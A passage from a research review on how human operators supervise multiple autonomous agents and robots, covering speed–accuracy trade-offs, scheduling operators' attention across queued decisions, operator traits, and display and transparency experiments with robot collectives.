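| 6 | 5 | 50.0% | 3.00 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 3 | 11.9% | 1.19 | 1.19 |

An operator who splits the time equally among all ten decisions gets only about one right, because three seconds is too short for any of them. The best plan is to handle four and skip the other six. Handling five produces almost as many correct answers but 1.34 wrong ones instead of 0.30, which matters if a wrong command does more harm than no command.

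With a default that is right with probability d, the expected total is

$$Nd + m\,[f(T/m) - d]$$

so the operator adds value only by being more accurate than the default in the time available. In the example, handling four decisions raises the total from 7.00 to 7.90, while hurrying through all ten lowers it to 1.19, because hasty answers replace a fairly good default. If the default were right 80 per cent of the time, the operator should handle only three.

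An accuracy of 12 per cent is possible, even though guessing between two answers would be right half the time, because Srivastava and colleagues define f(t) as the chance of recognising something that is really there. The curve suits an operator who reports nothing until the evidence is strong. It leaves out the cases where nothing is there and a hasty "nothing" would be correct.

The advice to skip depends on this shape. Suppose instead that the operator starts with no leaning either way, so that accuracy follows the deadline formula of the drift-diffusion model and each extra second adds less than the one before. If accuracy is still 92.4 per cent after 7.5 seconds, it is already 82 per cent after three. Sharing the time among all ten decisions then gives 8.18 correct answers, compared with 7.90 from handling four and leaving six to the default. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing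 Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) says that laboratory research overwhelmingly supports an S-shaped curve, but that conclusive evidence of speed–accuracy trade-offs in more complex decisions is scarce. A designer should therefore measure how accurate operators are after a short look before telling them to skip cases.

### What waiting costs

Decisions may also lose value while they wait. In a second version of the model, each waiting decision loses c units of value per second, where a correct answer is worth one unit. If k decisions are waiting, including the current one, the operator should choose the time t that maximises

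$$f(t) - c\,k\,t$$

With c = 0.02, a decision that waits 50 seconds loses as much as a correct answer is worth. For ten decisions and the same curve as before, under the formula, the operator skips four immediately and spends 6.8, 7.1, 7.3, 7.7, 8.1 and 8.9 seconds on the other six, taking more time as fewer decisions are left to delay.

The best time to spend on a decision therefore shrinks as the queue grows, then drops abruptly to zero. It is 6.8 seconds with six decisions waiting and zero with seven. Examining the first of seven decisions for 6.6 seconds, the most useful length, would still lose more through delay than it gained in accuracy. If a default action is right 70 per cent of the time, the operator should leave nine of the ten decisions to it and examine only the last.

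Srivastava and colleagues find that when new decisions keep arriving, the average benefit per decision is highest if only one is waiting at any time. With c = 0.01, their rule implies one new decision about every nine seconds. Software could hold decisions back to keep this pace, which may work better than asking the operator to go faster. But the benefit is averaged only over decisions that reach the operator, so it leaves out what is lost when the system sends fewer.

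### Decisions that differ in difficulty and importance

Real queues mix easy and hard decisions. Suppose five of the ten decisions are easy, with an accuracy curve that reaches 50 per cent after two seconds, and the other five follow the original curve. With 30 seconds and no default action, the best plan is to spend 3.4 seconds on each easy decision and 6.4 seconds on each of two hard ones, and to skip the other three. This gives 5.65 correct answers, compared with 4.25 from dividing the time equally.

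The best plan can reverse when some decisions matter more than others. If each hard decision is worth three times as much as an easy one, the operator should spend 7.5 seconds on each of four hard decisions and skip all the easy ones.

In a later paper, Srivastava and colleagues let each decision have its own accuracy curve, importance and deadline. When decisions have deadlines, the software plans a few decisions ahead, and it does this efficiently by considering only a limited set of possible times. Without deadlines, finding the best plan becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. No known method solves every large case quickly, but they describe a fast method that always achieves at least half the best possible value.

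The quality of the default action can also vary from case to case. In the experiment with four robot collectives, the default was the robots' own choice. With the original model, an operator raised success by 25 percentage points on easy decisions and 50 points on hard ones, which is a good reason to give hard decisions more attention. With the bias-reducing model, the gain was about 18 points on easy decisions and 17 on hard ones, so difficulty alone was a poor guide to where the operator was most useful.

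An operator can postpone some decisions without penalty because the agent has other work to do. Suppose each answer takes one minute. One software agent incurs a penalty of three units for each minute until it finishes, but it has two minutes of other work left. Another incurs two units a minute and can do nothing until it gets an answer. If the operator answers the first agent first, both finish after two minutes, for a total penalty of 10. In the opposite order, the second agent finishes after one minute and the first still finishes after two, for a total of 8. The operator should therefore answer the second agent first, even though the first agent's task is more urgent.

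Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this problem for AI agents that can look for missing information themselves, continue with other work or ask a person they all share. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always put the questions in the best order, because the right choice depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible and was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. However, the model assumes that every answer takes the same time and is correct, so it leaves out how hurrying affects accuracy.

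### Tired operators and quick inspections

An operator's accuracy curve can change during a shift, so the later model by Srivastava and colleagues includes fatigue, memory and workload. When the operator has recently been busy more than 85 per cent of the time, the software suggests a rest until that share falls to 70 per cent. It treats fatigue as constant over the next few decisions because it builds up over hours, while each decision takes seconds.

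In a simulation of a drone watching four regions, as suspicion about a region grew, the software told the operator to use all the time allowed for that region's images, and the queue became much longer. Once the system had confirmed a problem, it dropped waiting images until one was left. This may be sensible if the suspicious region matters most, but a problem in another region could go unseen.

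In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, Gupta and Srivastava (2022) replace the choice of an exact time with a choice between a quick and a careful inspection. Careful inspections bring a higher reward but take longer and tire the operator faster. The operator can also skip a case or, if overworked, rest. Under certain conditions, as the queue grows, the best policy for an overworked operator changes from careful inspection to quick inspection, then to resting, and finally to skipping cases. The queue lengths at which the policy changes depend on how overworked the operator is.

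In the model, resting can help even while cases pile up, because a rested operator works faster afterwards. Outside those conditions, the policy can be less orderly. In one simulation, as the queue grew, the best action changed from careful inspection to skipping, then to quick inspection, then back to skipping. Operators might find such advice hard to trust. The software would also need a measure of the operator's mental state, perhaps from brain activity or eye movements. Gupta and Srivastava leave experiments with people to future work, and Srivastava and colleagues had not tested their system on people either.

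### How sensitive the plans are to their assumptions

A small error in the accuracy curve can make the recommended plan worse than having no operator. Suppose each of the original ten decisions takes two seconds longer than the software assumes, because the operator is slow or needs to reorient after each switch. An operator who follows the plan and handles four decisions then gets 2.49 right on average, instead of 3.70. The 70 per cent default on the other six brings the total to 6.69, less than the 7.00 the system would achieve alone. Handling only three decisions would have given a total of 7.76.

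An operator who is two seconds faster than assumed will skip too many decisions. Without a default, handling four decisions gives 3.96 correct answers, while handling seven would give 5.48. The right number to skip therefore differs between operators, and software that uses an average curve will give some of them bad advice.

The plans also assume that the software can tell how hard each case is before anyone looks at it. In the mixed queue of five easy and five hard decisions, that information made it possible to get 5.65 right. If the cases look alike and each gets a fixed time, the best plan is to pick six at random and spend five seconds on each, which gets only 4.36 right. Operators can recover some of this loss if, instead of spending a fixed time, they stop early when a case turns out to be clear, as in the drift-diffusion model with a threshold.

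Another assumption is that mistakes don't add decisions to the queue. Hubbard and colleagues model an organisation in which each wrong command creates new requests for decisions. If ten new decisions arrive every hour and each mistake leads to two more, the total settles at 12.5 an hour when 10 per cent of decisions are wrong and at 25 when 30 per cent are wrong. At 50 per cent it grows without limit. Since a heavier load also makes people less accurate, a modest increase in work can start a spiral in which hurrying creates more decisions than it clears. The researchers suggest measures including dropping excess work and letting subordinates act unless someone stops them. They tested these ideas only in simulations, but the arithmetic applies wherever an operator has to repair earlier mistakes.

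### How many agents can one person handle?

Dividing time well matters less if the operator has too many agents. Fan-out, the largest number of agents one person can handle, falls when interactions take longer or agents wait longer for help. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) credits Olsen with the original fan-out formula, which did not include waiting time.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Interaction time averaged 82 seconds. Drones also waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem.

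Suppose these averages apply to each problem and every drone runs well for ten minutes between problems. The formula gives a fan-out of 8.4 if no problem has to wait. Counting the time problems spend in the queue lowers it to 6.2, and also counting the time they go unnoticed lowers it to 2.6. Faster decisions that halved both interaction time and queue time would raise the fan-out only to 2.9, while better alerts that halved the time problems go unnoticed would raise it to 3.4.

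More automation helped but didn't remove the problem. In the most automated version of the experiment, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Waiting still reduced predicted capacity by 36 per cent, because operators failed to notice when the mission plan needed changing. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them, but its operators became preoccupied with improving the future schedule and lost track of what was happening now. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it illustrates how such advice can distract operators from their current tasks.

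A low average workload doesn't guarantee short waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, measured how often single robots needed help with four tasks and estimated that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time. At the highest workload, if the robots need help independently of one another, about a quarter of requests would come while another robot already needed help. The overlap could be much greater if the robots all face the same obstacle at once.

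Controlling more robots also does not always mean getting more done. Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. People in pairs each controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. When the task included both bombs and mines, they also felt less time pressure and answered 42 per cent more questions on a side task. Whetten and colleagues conclude that having each person control fewer robots (lower fan-out) did not reduce performance. But in the task with both bombs and mines, each pair found only about 31 mines, compared with 28 for one person alone, perhaps because the easy mines ran out. The task gave pairs little chance to use the spare capacity that the second person added.

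Pairs found more mines when one partner concentrated on finding them. *HELP* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in robot training, where two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over remotely when a robot needs help, while the other watches the robots on site and resets them. This arrangement is meant to reduce the burden of switching between tasks.

### Should software direct the operator's attention?

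Operators don't reliably find a good plan on their own. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people used simulated robots to collect objects from a building within eight minutes. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. They did best with four to six robots. With eight, they sent too many into the building and couldn't get them all out in time. They could have avoided this by leaving some robots idle, but only three did.

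Crandall and colleagues then computed which robots the operator should attend to first in each minute of the mission. Their model predicted that the new priorities would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points. To test this, they had 12 people use three versions of the system. Operators chose robots freely in one version, the software highlighted its recommendations in another, and the software chose the next robot for them in the third.

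The scores did not differ significantly, and the average was lowest when the software chose. Operators in that version took 1.6 seconds longer to deal with each robot than when they chose freely, partly because they had to work out what was happening to a robot they hadn't selected. The model was built on the assumption that changing the order would not affect this time. A computer upgrade had also made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut visual search time from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original predictions inaccurate. Once Crandall and colleagues entered the actual times, the model predicted the results fairly well.

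In the model, the best priorities stayed the same when switching between robots took half or twice as long, but changed when the visual search became much faster or slower. Changing the relative value of objects and robots made no difference, because the same plan was good for both. Unequal stakes should matter more where saving one agent means neglecting another.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that models should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and some said these had helped them notice robots they would otherwise have missed. Eight liked the automatic choice least, although it lowered their reported workload. The case for guidance is reasonable but rests more on people's preferences and the model's fragility than on performance. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference in scores. The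 statistical test also seems to have treated each person's three scores as if they came from different people, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Later studies show that software can help with narrower choices. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a robot nursing assistant, one remotely and one on site. The task took less time when software chose who should deal with each failure than when the two people alternated. The improvement came from choosing the right person, so it doesn't show how long that person should spend on a failure.

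*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested alerts on people who supervised a robot while classifying objects. A system that had learned in simulation when to interrupt sent fewer alerts than a fixed threshold rule, and people performed better with it. They found the alerts most useful when they were focused on classifying objects. The alerts addressed the largest delay Cummings and Mitchell measured, the time before an operator notices a problem, and left the operator to decide how to respond.

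## Do some operators lose less accuracy when they decide quickly?

To find out whether some operators lose less accuracy when they hurry, researchers would need to test the same people with more and less time, then check whether a trait predicts how far each person's accuracy falls. Most studies of operators' traits instead measure accuracy, speed or an overall score that may combine the two. These studies can help an employer choose people who supervise autonomous systems better, but those people won't necessarily lose less accuracy when they hurry.

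### How a trait could change the trade-off

In the drift-diffusion model, operators could differ in how fast they gather evidence (the drift rate) or how much they require before deciding (the threshold). They could also differ in how long they take to find things on the screen and enter a command.

A higher decision threshold makes an operator slower and more accurate but no more capable, so neither speed nor accuracy alone shows which operator is better.

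The other two differences affect how well a person can work to a deadline. The table shows the results of the deadline formula for three imaginary operators, with the time each one spends handling the interface already subtracted.

| Operator | Drift rate | Handling time | Accuracy with 4 units | Accuracy with 1 unit | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.5% | 63.8% | 18.7 |
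| Gathers evidence faster | 1.0 | 0.5 | 96.9% | 76.0% | 20.9 |
| Handles the interface faster | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83.8% | 68.2% | 15.6 |

The operator who gathers evidence fastest loses the most accuracy when hurried but is still the most accurate at both deadlines. Someone who is already close to guessing loses less because their accuracy can't fall much further. An employer should therefore look for people who are accurate when hurried, even if their accuracy falls more than other people's.

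Operators who handle the interface quickly are about one percentage point more accurate than slower operators when there is plenty of time, and more than four points more accurate when there isn't. A test without time pressure could easily miss this advantage.

### Spatial ability, working memory and attention

Mental abilities predict performance with automation better than personality does. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined the results of earlier studies for the US Air Force. The table gives some of their average correlations. The last column uses each correlation to estimate the percentage of people with above-average scores on a trait who would also be above average at the task, assuming that both follow bell curves. The figure would be 50 per cent if the trait did not predict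 performance.

| Trait | Usual measure | Correlation with performance | Above average at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | Puzzles, such as comparing rotated cubes | 0.52 | 67% |
| Working memory | Tests of remembering, monitoring and switching | 0.43 | 64% |
| Attentional control | Questionnaire on focusing and shifting attention | 0.33 | 61% |
| Video-game experience | Questions on how often and how long people play | 0.30 | 60% |
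| Conscientiousness | Personality questionnaire | 0.26 | 58% |
| Neuroticism | Personality questionnaire | −0.17 | 45% |

These figures describe performance in general, not the speed–accuracy trade-off. Brady and colleagues suggest that future research check whether the correlations differ between accuracy and response time. They also found no suitable studies of general mental ability, so spatial ability and working memory may predict performance partly because they reflect general mental ability.

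Spatial ability is the ability to picture and rotate objects in the mind, which could help an operator read a map or match a camera view to a location. Brady and colleagues cite research by Chen and Barnes that links it to finding targets and editing routes. But some tests of spatial ability also reward speed. One common version gives people three minutes to compare 21 pairs of cubes, or less than nine seconds a pair. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well someone works under time pressure. That would make the test more useful for choosing operators but harder to interpret.

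Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. A good working memory might help an operator return to a half-finished decision without starting again. In the experiments with robot collectives, Roundtree and colleagues tested the working memory of the 28 people who used the individual-agent display. With the bias-reducing model, people with higher scores were better at predicting what a collective would do next (correlation +0.45) but slightly less successful on easy decisions (−0.17). The correlation on easy decisions was also negative with the baseline model (−0.15).

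Both negative correlations are weak and may be due to chance. People with better memories may instead have put more effort into the questions about the situation, which the researchers had added as a second task, leaving less attention for the robots. In either case, the result gives no reason to prefer operators with poor memories.

Attentional control is the ability to concentrate on one thing and switch to another when necessary. Of the three abilities, it seems the most relevant to an operator with several decisions waiting. Brady and colleagues report that Chen and Barnes, like an earlier study, found that people with better attentional control could attend to more tasks without performing worse. They would need to hurry each decision less, but this finding doesn't show that they would be more accurate if they did hurry. The usual questionnaire also asks people to judge their own attention,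 so it may partly measure confidence.

### Computers and video games

Regular computer use could help an operator find information and enter commands faster. Roundtree and colleagues asked participants how many hours a week they used a desktop or laptop computer, with four answers ranging from none to more than eight. People who used computers more were slightly more successful on easy decisions with the individual-agent display (correlations of 0.16 for the bias-reducing model and 0.15 for the baseline).

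A correlation as small as 0.16 may correspond to a large difference between groups of very unequal size. The published averages imply that only five of the 28 people with this display used a computer for eight hours a week or less. If those five made a proportionate share of the decisions, their success rate was roughly 16 percentage points lower than everyone else's. Five people are too few to establish whether computer use was the reason.

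*Human collective visualization transparency* reports that, in the same experiments, participants' ratings of their own video-game skill, from 1 to 7, had no significant correlation with success using either display. This does not necessarily conflict with the correlation of 0.30 that Brady and colleagues found, because they looked mostly at how much people played rather than how good they were. Self-rated skill may also be a poor guide to actual skill.

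If gamers make better operators, it may be because people who already have quick reactions or good spatial ability enjoy games more, rather than because games improve those abilities. Brady and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, which found only low correlations between video-game skill and mental ability, and no evidence that training people on games improved that ability. Gaming experience might therefore help an employer identify good candidates even if playing games would not make existing staff better operators.

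### Personality and reliance on automation

Conscientiousness may be a disadvantage when there is too much to do. Brady and colleagues found that conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring tasks (a correlation of +0.19) but slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07). The second correlation is tiny, but it was negative in every study they included. They also describe research by Lin in which conscientious people under a high workload relied less on automation, made less accurate decisions and missed more tasks. These people may have spent too long checking work the automation could have done well enough.

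This is some of the most relevant evidence on personality, because the workload was high and the researchers counted both errors and missed tasks. But a high workload differs from a shorter deadline for each decision. To show that conscientious people lose more accuracy by hurrying, researchers would have to compare them with less conscientious people under both short and long deadlines.

Brady and colleagues also report that, in a flight simulator, people who were more open to trying new activities responded more slowly and less accurately. A higher threshold can't explain this, since it would have made them more accurate. They may have gathered evidence more slowly, or paid less attention to a task that offered little novelty.

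Evidence on the other main personality traits is weak. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, was associated with slightly worse performance. The average correlation for extraversion was close to zero, but its confidence interval ran from −0.44 to +0.36, so extraversion could help, hurt or make no difference. Many studies also used very short questionnaires, some with only ten questions for five traits, which makes any real relationship harder to detect.

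People also differ in how readily they rely on automation. Researchers measure this with questionnaires about, for example, whether people expect automated systems to work perfectly. Brady and colleagues found that high expectations were moderately correlated with trust in automation, but all the estimates came from the same group of researchers. Greater trust also does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. The experiments with timers suggest that a person who readily accepts advice will do well in a hurry if the advice is good and badly if it is poor.

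*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied operators who supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. A software agent suggested route changes, which were right 66 per cent of the time, and the operator had to accept or reject each one. Some operators saw only the suggestion, some also saw the reason for it, and some saw the reason and how old the information was. Before the task, participants completed tests or questionnaires on spatial ability, working memory, attentional control and their tendency to become complacent about automation.

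The study treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. In its second experiment, operators who also saw the age of the information performed worse and decided faster, which fits that interpretation. But a skilled operator may also decide quickly, so speed alone isn't enough to identify complacency. The warning sign is quickly accepting a suggestion that the operator had enough information to reject.

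Traits made a notable difference to performance, trust and complacent behaviour in the second experiment, where participants had information about the proposed route as well as the current one, but not in the first. Wright and colleagues conclude that personal differences may matter more when operators know more about the situation. This is plausible, since a good memory helps only when operators have information to remember. However, they split participants into high and low scorers within each version of the task. The first experiment had 60 participants, which left about ten in each group on average, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

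### How operators feel during a shift

An operator's state of mind can matter more than personality. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones with help from automation that was right either 60 or 87 per cent of the time. They had 30 seconds to count the diamonds on a map and 20 seconds to check whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, after which the image disappeared.

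Researchers measured the students' personalities by having them rate how well 40 adjectives described them. Personality did not predict accuracy, reliance on the automation or the share of images missed. But students who felt more distressed during the session missed more images. They were also less accurate at checking tanks with the less reliable automation, but tended to be more accurate with the more reliable one.

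Missing an image is partly a failure of speed, so this comes close to testing the trade-off. But every student had the same time limits, and the link with distress doesn't prove that distress caused the poor performance, because the students reported their feelings at the end of the session, when those who had done badly may have been upset about it.

With the less reliable automation, accuracy at checking tanks fell below its initial level for about an hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes of the session, perhaps because the students could see that it was almost over. A short test at the start of a shift would have missed this decline.

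Little of this evidence applies to older operators. The students in the two-hour simulation were 18 to 31, and the participants in Wright and colleagues' first experiment were 18 to 32. Only four of the 28 people who used the abstract display with the robot collectives were over 30, and none was over 50. Roundtree and colleagues recorded age but report no correlation between age and success, and with so few older participants they were unlikely to find a reliable one. Older operators may also have more experience, so a study of age would need to compare people of different ages who have done similar work for similar lengths of time.

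### Does the abstract display make operators more alike?

*Human collective visualization transparency* concludes that the abstract display let people with different abilities perform about equally well. The main evidence is that traits such as computer use were not significantly correlated with success when people used this display with the bias-reducing model. If this is true, an employer could choose operators from a wider group.

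However, finding no correlation in a sample of 28 is weak evidence that people performed alike. If a trait had a true correlation of 0.3 with operators' average success, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The abstract display also left less room for differences to appear. With the bias-reducing model, operators got 94 per cent of easy decisions right, compared with 81 per cent with the individual-agent display.

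The difference between the displays is also uncertain. For easy decisions with the bias-reducing model, the correlation between computer use and success was 0.16 on the individual-agent display. Even if the correlation on the abstract display had been zero, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Roundtree and colleagues' later analysis adds a counterexample. With the abstract display and the baseline model, people who used computers more were more successful on hard decisions (correlation +0.17). This evidence is weak too, because only three of the 28 people used a computer for eight hours a week or less. Those three would have made about 15 of the 139 hard decisions. The correlation could arise if they got about four of those wrong, instead of the one or two expected at the others' error rate.

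Roundtree and colleagues also say that people performed about equally well with the abstract display regardless of their working memory capacity. But they tested working memory only in the people who used the other display, so they had no data to support this claim.

Chance could account for some of the correlations on both displays. Computer use, spatial ability and working memory could each be related to success on easy, hard or all decisions, with two models and two displays (one for working memory). That makes 30 possible correlations, of which six were significant. We would expect one or two by chance, and possibly more here because the same few people contributed to many of the tests. The correlation of 0.16 would also no longer be significant if lasting differences between people accounted for just 10 per cent of the variation in success, because each person's decisions would then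 not be independent.

None of these analyses compares traits with decision time, so even a perfectly reliable correlation between a trait and success would not show whether the better operators were quicker, more careful or both.

### Choosing and training operators

The evidence supports selecting operators partly, but not solely, on tests of spatial ability and working memory. Even for spatial ability, the best predictor in the table, about a third of people with above-average scores would be below average at the task. The case for selecting on personality is weaker, especially since conscientiousness seems to help with some kinds of work and hinder others.

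A trial of the actual job would test candidates more directly, and the employer wouldn't have to guess which traits matter. Candidates could supervise several simulated vehicles under short and long deadlines, with both good and bad automated advice. The employer could then measure their accuracy at the deadline the job requires and how often they missed a vehicle that needed help.

Ranking candidates by how little accuracy they lose would be much less reliable. Suppose each person makes 50 decisions under each of two deadlines, and average accuracy falls from 85 to 70 per cent. Chance alone would typically shift a person's measured loss by about eight percentage points in either direction, which could easily hide real differences between people.

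The same problem makes the trade-off hard to study. If people's true losses typically differed from the average by five points, and a trait correlated with those losses at 0.4, the measured correlation would be only about 0.2. Researchers would need around 180 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In the experiments with robot collectives, each group had 28 people and the analysis covered only twelve decisions per person with each model.

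Training should depend on why an operator struggles. Someone who is slow to find information or enter commands may need practice with the interface, which should help most when time is short. Someone who gathers enough evidence but keeps checking may need practice deciding when to stop. The students who judged moving dots became less overcautious as they went on, so people may be able to learn when to stop. Brady and colleagues also suggest that conscientious operators may check less if they understand what the automation does well.

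An operator who becomes distressed or inattentive may need a shorter shift or a lighter workload rather than more practice at deciding quickly. Such practice could make matters worse if it teaches the operator to accept advice without checking it. Training should therefore include wrong advice and measure how often operators catch it, as well as how fast they respond.

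## Can displays and automation make decisions both faster and better?

Some changes to displays and automation make decisions both faster and more accurate, mostly by helping operators notice problems sooner or compare options more easily. Other changes save time by having operators check less, which reduces accuracy, or improve accuracy by giving them more to read, which slows them down.

In the drift-diffusion model, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 on the hard decision (drift rate 0.5) increases accuracy from 73 to 88 per cent but lengthens the decision from 0.92 to 3.05 time units. A display that doubled the drift rate, with the threshold still at 1, would give the same accuracy in 0.76 units. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a display is better, because the display may only have made people more careful.

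### Showing every robot or only each group

The individual-agent display in the collective experiments showed all 800 robots as moving dots, coloured by whether each was undecided, supporting a site or committed to one. The abstract display had one icon for each collective, with four sections that each grew brighter as more robots entered the corresponding state. Each site's icon showed its value in green and its support in blue. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures.

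Operators using the bias-reducing model did better with the abstract display on both easy and hard decisions. The table, which uses figures from *Human collective visualization transparency*, also shows how the robots did without an operator in the simulations for each display. Times are in minutes.

| Decisions | Display | Success: robots alone | Success: with operator | Time: robots alone | Time: with operator |
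|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Individual-agent | 77.2% | 81.4% | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Easy | Abstract | 76.7% | 94.4% | 4.17 | 3.37 |
| Hard | Individual-agent | 62.1% | 66.2% | 5.73 | 5.09 |
| Hard | Abstract | 64.0% | 81.4% | 5.77 | 4.67 |

On hard decisions, success was 15 percentage points higher with the abstract display, and decisions took 25 seconds less. On easy decisions, the differences were 13 points and 24 seconds. All four differences were statistically significant.

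The robots did about equally well alone in both sets of simulations, so people with the abstract display are unlikely to have had easier problems. Compared with the robots alone, operators with the individual-agent display raised success by only about 4 points. Operators with the abstract display raised it by more than 17 points and saved nearly twice as much time.

The display may not have caused all of this difference, because participants were not randomly assigned to displays. The individual-agent group came from Oregon State and the abstract-display group from Vanderbilt, so the groups may also have differed in ability, motivation or training.

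Higher accuracy also explains part of the time saved on easy decisions. With the individual-agent display, the correlation between time and success implies that wrong choices on easy decisions took roughly 106 seconds longer than right ones. Cutting wrong choices by 13 percentage points would therefore shorten the average easy decision by about 14 seconds, more than half of the 24 seconds saved. On hard decisions, right choices were not reliably faster than wrong ones, so the 25 seconds saved there need another explanation.

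People with the abstract display had more clutter on their screens because they relied more on the pop-up windows, so a tidier screen is not an obvious explanation. They also clicked on sites, one of the steps in giving a command, nearly twice as often (186 times on average, compared with 98). The paper reports no significant difference in clicks, but this gap is more than five times its standard error. The abstract display may have encouraged people to intervene more, or the Vanderbilt group may have been more inclined to intervene anyway.

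Abstract displays aren't always better in other tasks. *Human collective visualization transparency* describes earlier research in which they worked worse than displays showing every robot when people had to guide a swarm to some places and keep it away from others. They worked as well or better when people had to recognise a swarm's structure, or when the capacity of the connection to the robots varied. An operator steering robots around an obstacle needs to know where they are, whereas an operator choosing a site mainly needs to know how many robots support it.

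Roundtree and colleagues tested each of the two displays with both the bias-reducing and baseline models and concluded that no combination was best on every measure. A display that works well with one decision algorithm may therefore need changes to work well with another.

### Adding predictions to the display

The abstract display left operators to work out what a command would do. Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024), in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, tested two new versions that predicted a command's effect. Both replaced the four-part icon with a bar that filled as a collective approached a decision. In the simpler version, a symbol showed whether a command would help, harm or make no difference. The other version also showed how likely the collective was to choose the best site, and used arrows to show how a command would change that likelihood.

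Twenty-five people each used both new displays in random order, so this comparison is fairer than the one between universities. The table also includes results for the original abstract display from the earlier experiment.

| Display | Easy: success | Easy: minutes | Hard: success | Hard: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With long-term predictions | 91.8% | 4.2 | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Simpler version | 96.9% | 4.3 | 81.0% | 4.5 |
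| Original abstract display | 94.4% | 3.4 | 81.4% | 4.7 |

With long-term predictions, people did better on hard decisions and worse on easy ones, but neither difference in success was significant. They took almost the same time with both displays, and overall success was nearly the same, at 89.7 and 89.0 per cent. If a person's scores with the two displays were unrelated, the true effect on hard decisions could range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 15.

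On hard decisions, the chosen sites had an average value of 97.0 with long-term predictions and 95.9 with the simpler display. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only about one point on a scale up to 100. The effect of the predictions was therefore more reliable, but much less important, than it appears from the success rates.

A plausible explanation for the higher accuracy on hard decisions is that long-term predictions are most useful when the best site is far away and a closer one is gaining support. On an easy decision, where the robots are likely to choose well anyway, the extra arrows may only distract people. Bhagat Smith and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy partly to people taking longer, but this is less plausible because the average times differed by no more than a few seconds.

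The arrows may also have misled people. On hard decisions, when operators told a collective to ignore a site, that site was the best one 14.3 per cent of the time with long-term predictions and 6.5 per cent of the time with the simpler display, a significant difference. The software based its forecasts only on how many robots currently supported each site, and chance had a large effect on the process, so the forecasts could easily be wrong.

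Predictions may work better when they make up for specific information that people lack. *Human collective visualization transparency* describes an experiment in which delayed communication made a swarm harder to control. When the display showed where each robot would be in 20 seconds, people with the delay did as well as people without it.

Neither new display clearly improved on the original. People using the original display were nearly a minute faster on easy decisions, but they had easier problems. Each site disappeared once a collective had taken it, so later decisions in the earlier experiment could involve fewer options, while collectives in the new experiment always had at least four. This may also explain why people answered only 64 per cent of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 90 per cent in the earlier experiment, although the new questions were harder too.

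Bhagat Smith and colleagues also say that success varied less with the new displays, but the figures are not comparable. The standard deviation of 39 points for hard decisions with the original display describes individual decisions, each scored as 0 or 100. The standard deviations of 12 and 17 points for the new displays appear to describe averages over a whole trial, which vary less than individual scores.

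The clearest improvement was in how operators used commands. With the original display, 44 per cent of the sites they abandoned were the best available, compared with 7 to 13 per cent with the new displays. Operators also almost stopped repeating commands that had already taken effect after the designers put a red X over each abandoned site. Some of the change may come from differences in participants and problems, but marking completed commands is a simple way to save operators time without hiding useful information.

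### When agents explain their reasoning

An autonomous agent can also tell the operator why it recommends a plan. Researchers call this transparency, and it may include the agent's goals, its reasons and how uncertain it is. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that varied how much of this information people saw while managing a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles with an agent's help. Greater transparency improved performance, and the study found no increase in response time.

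*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar gains in user tests of two systems, one for managing a team of vehicles and one for soldiers working with a ground robot. As the agents became more transparent, the human-agent teams performed better and people's trust more closely matched the agents' reliability.

Improving accuracy can also slow decisions. In a base-defence task where an agent proposed routes for several vehicles, people made better choices when they also saw its reasoning and uncertainty, but they took longer.

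The evidence for either pattern is limited. In its review of the subject, DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, found only five studies that varied an agent's transparency and measured effects on people, such as performance, response time and workload.

The drift-diffusion model suggests when to expect each result. Suppose an explanation doubles the drift rate from 0.5 to 1 but takes 0.5 time units to read. A hasty operator with a threshold of 1 becomes more accurate (88 per cent instead of 73) but slower, taking 1.26 units instead of 0.92. A careful operator with a threshold of 2 becomes both more accurate (98 per cent instead of 88) and faster, taking 2.43 units instead of 3.05. The time spent reading the explanation is less than the time it saves the careful operator in weighing evidence, but more than it saves the hasty operator, who spent little time weighing evidence to begin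 with.

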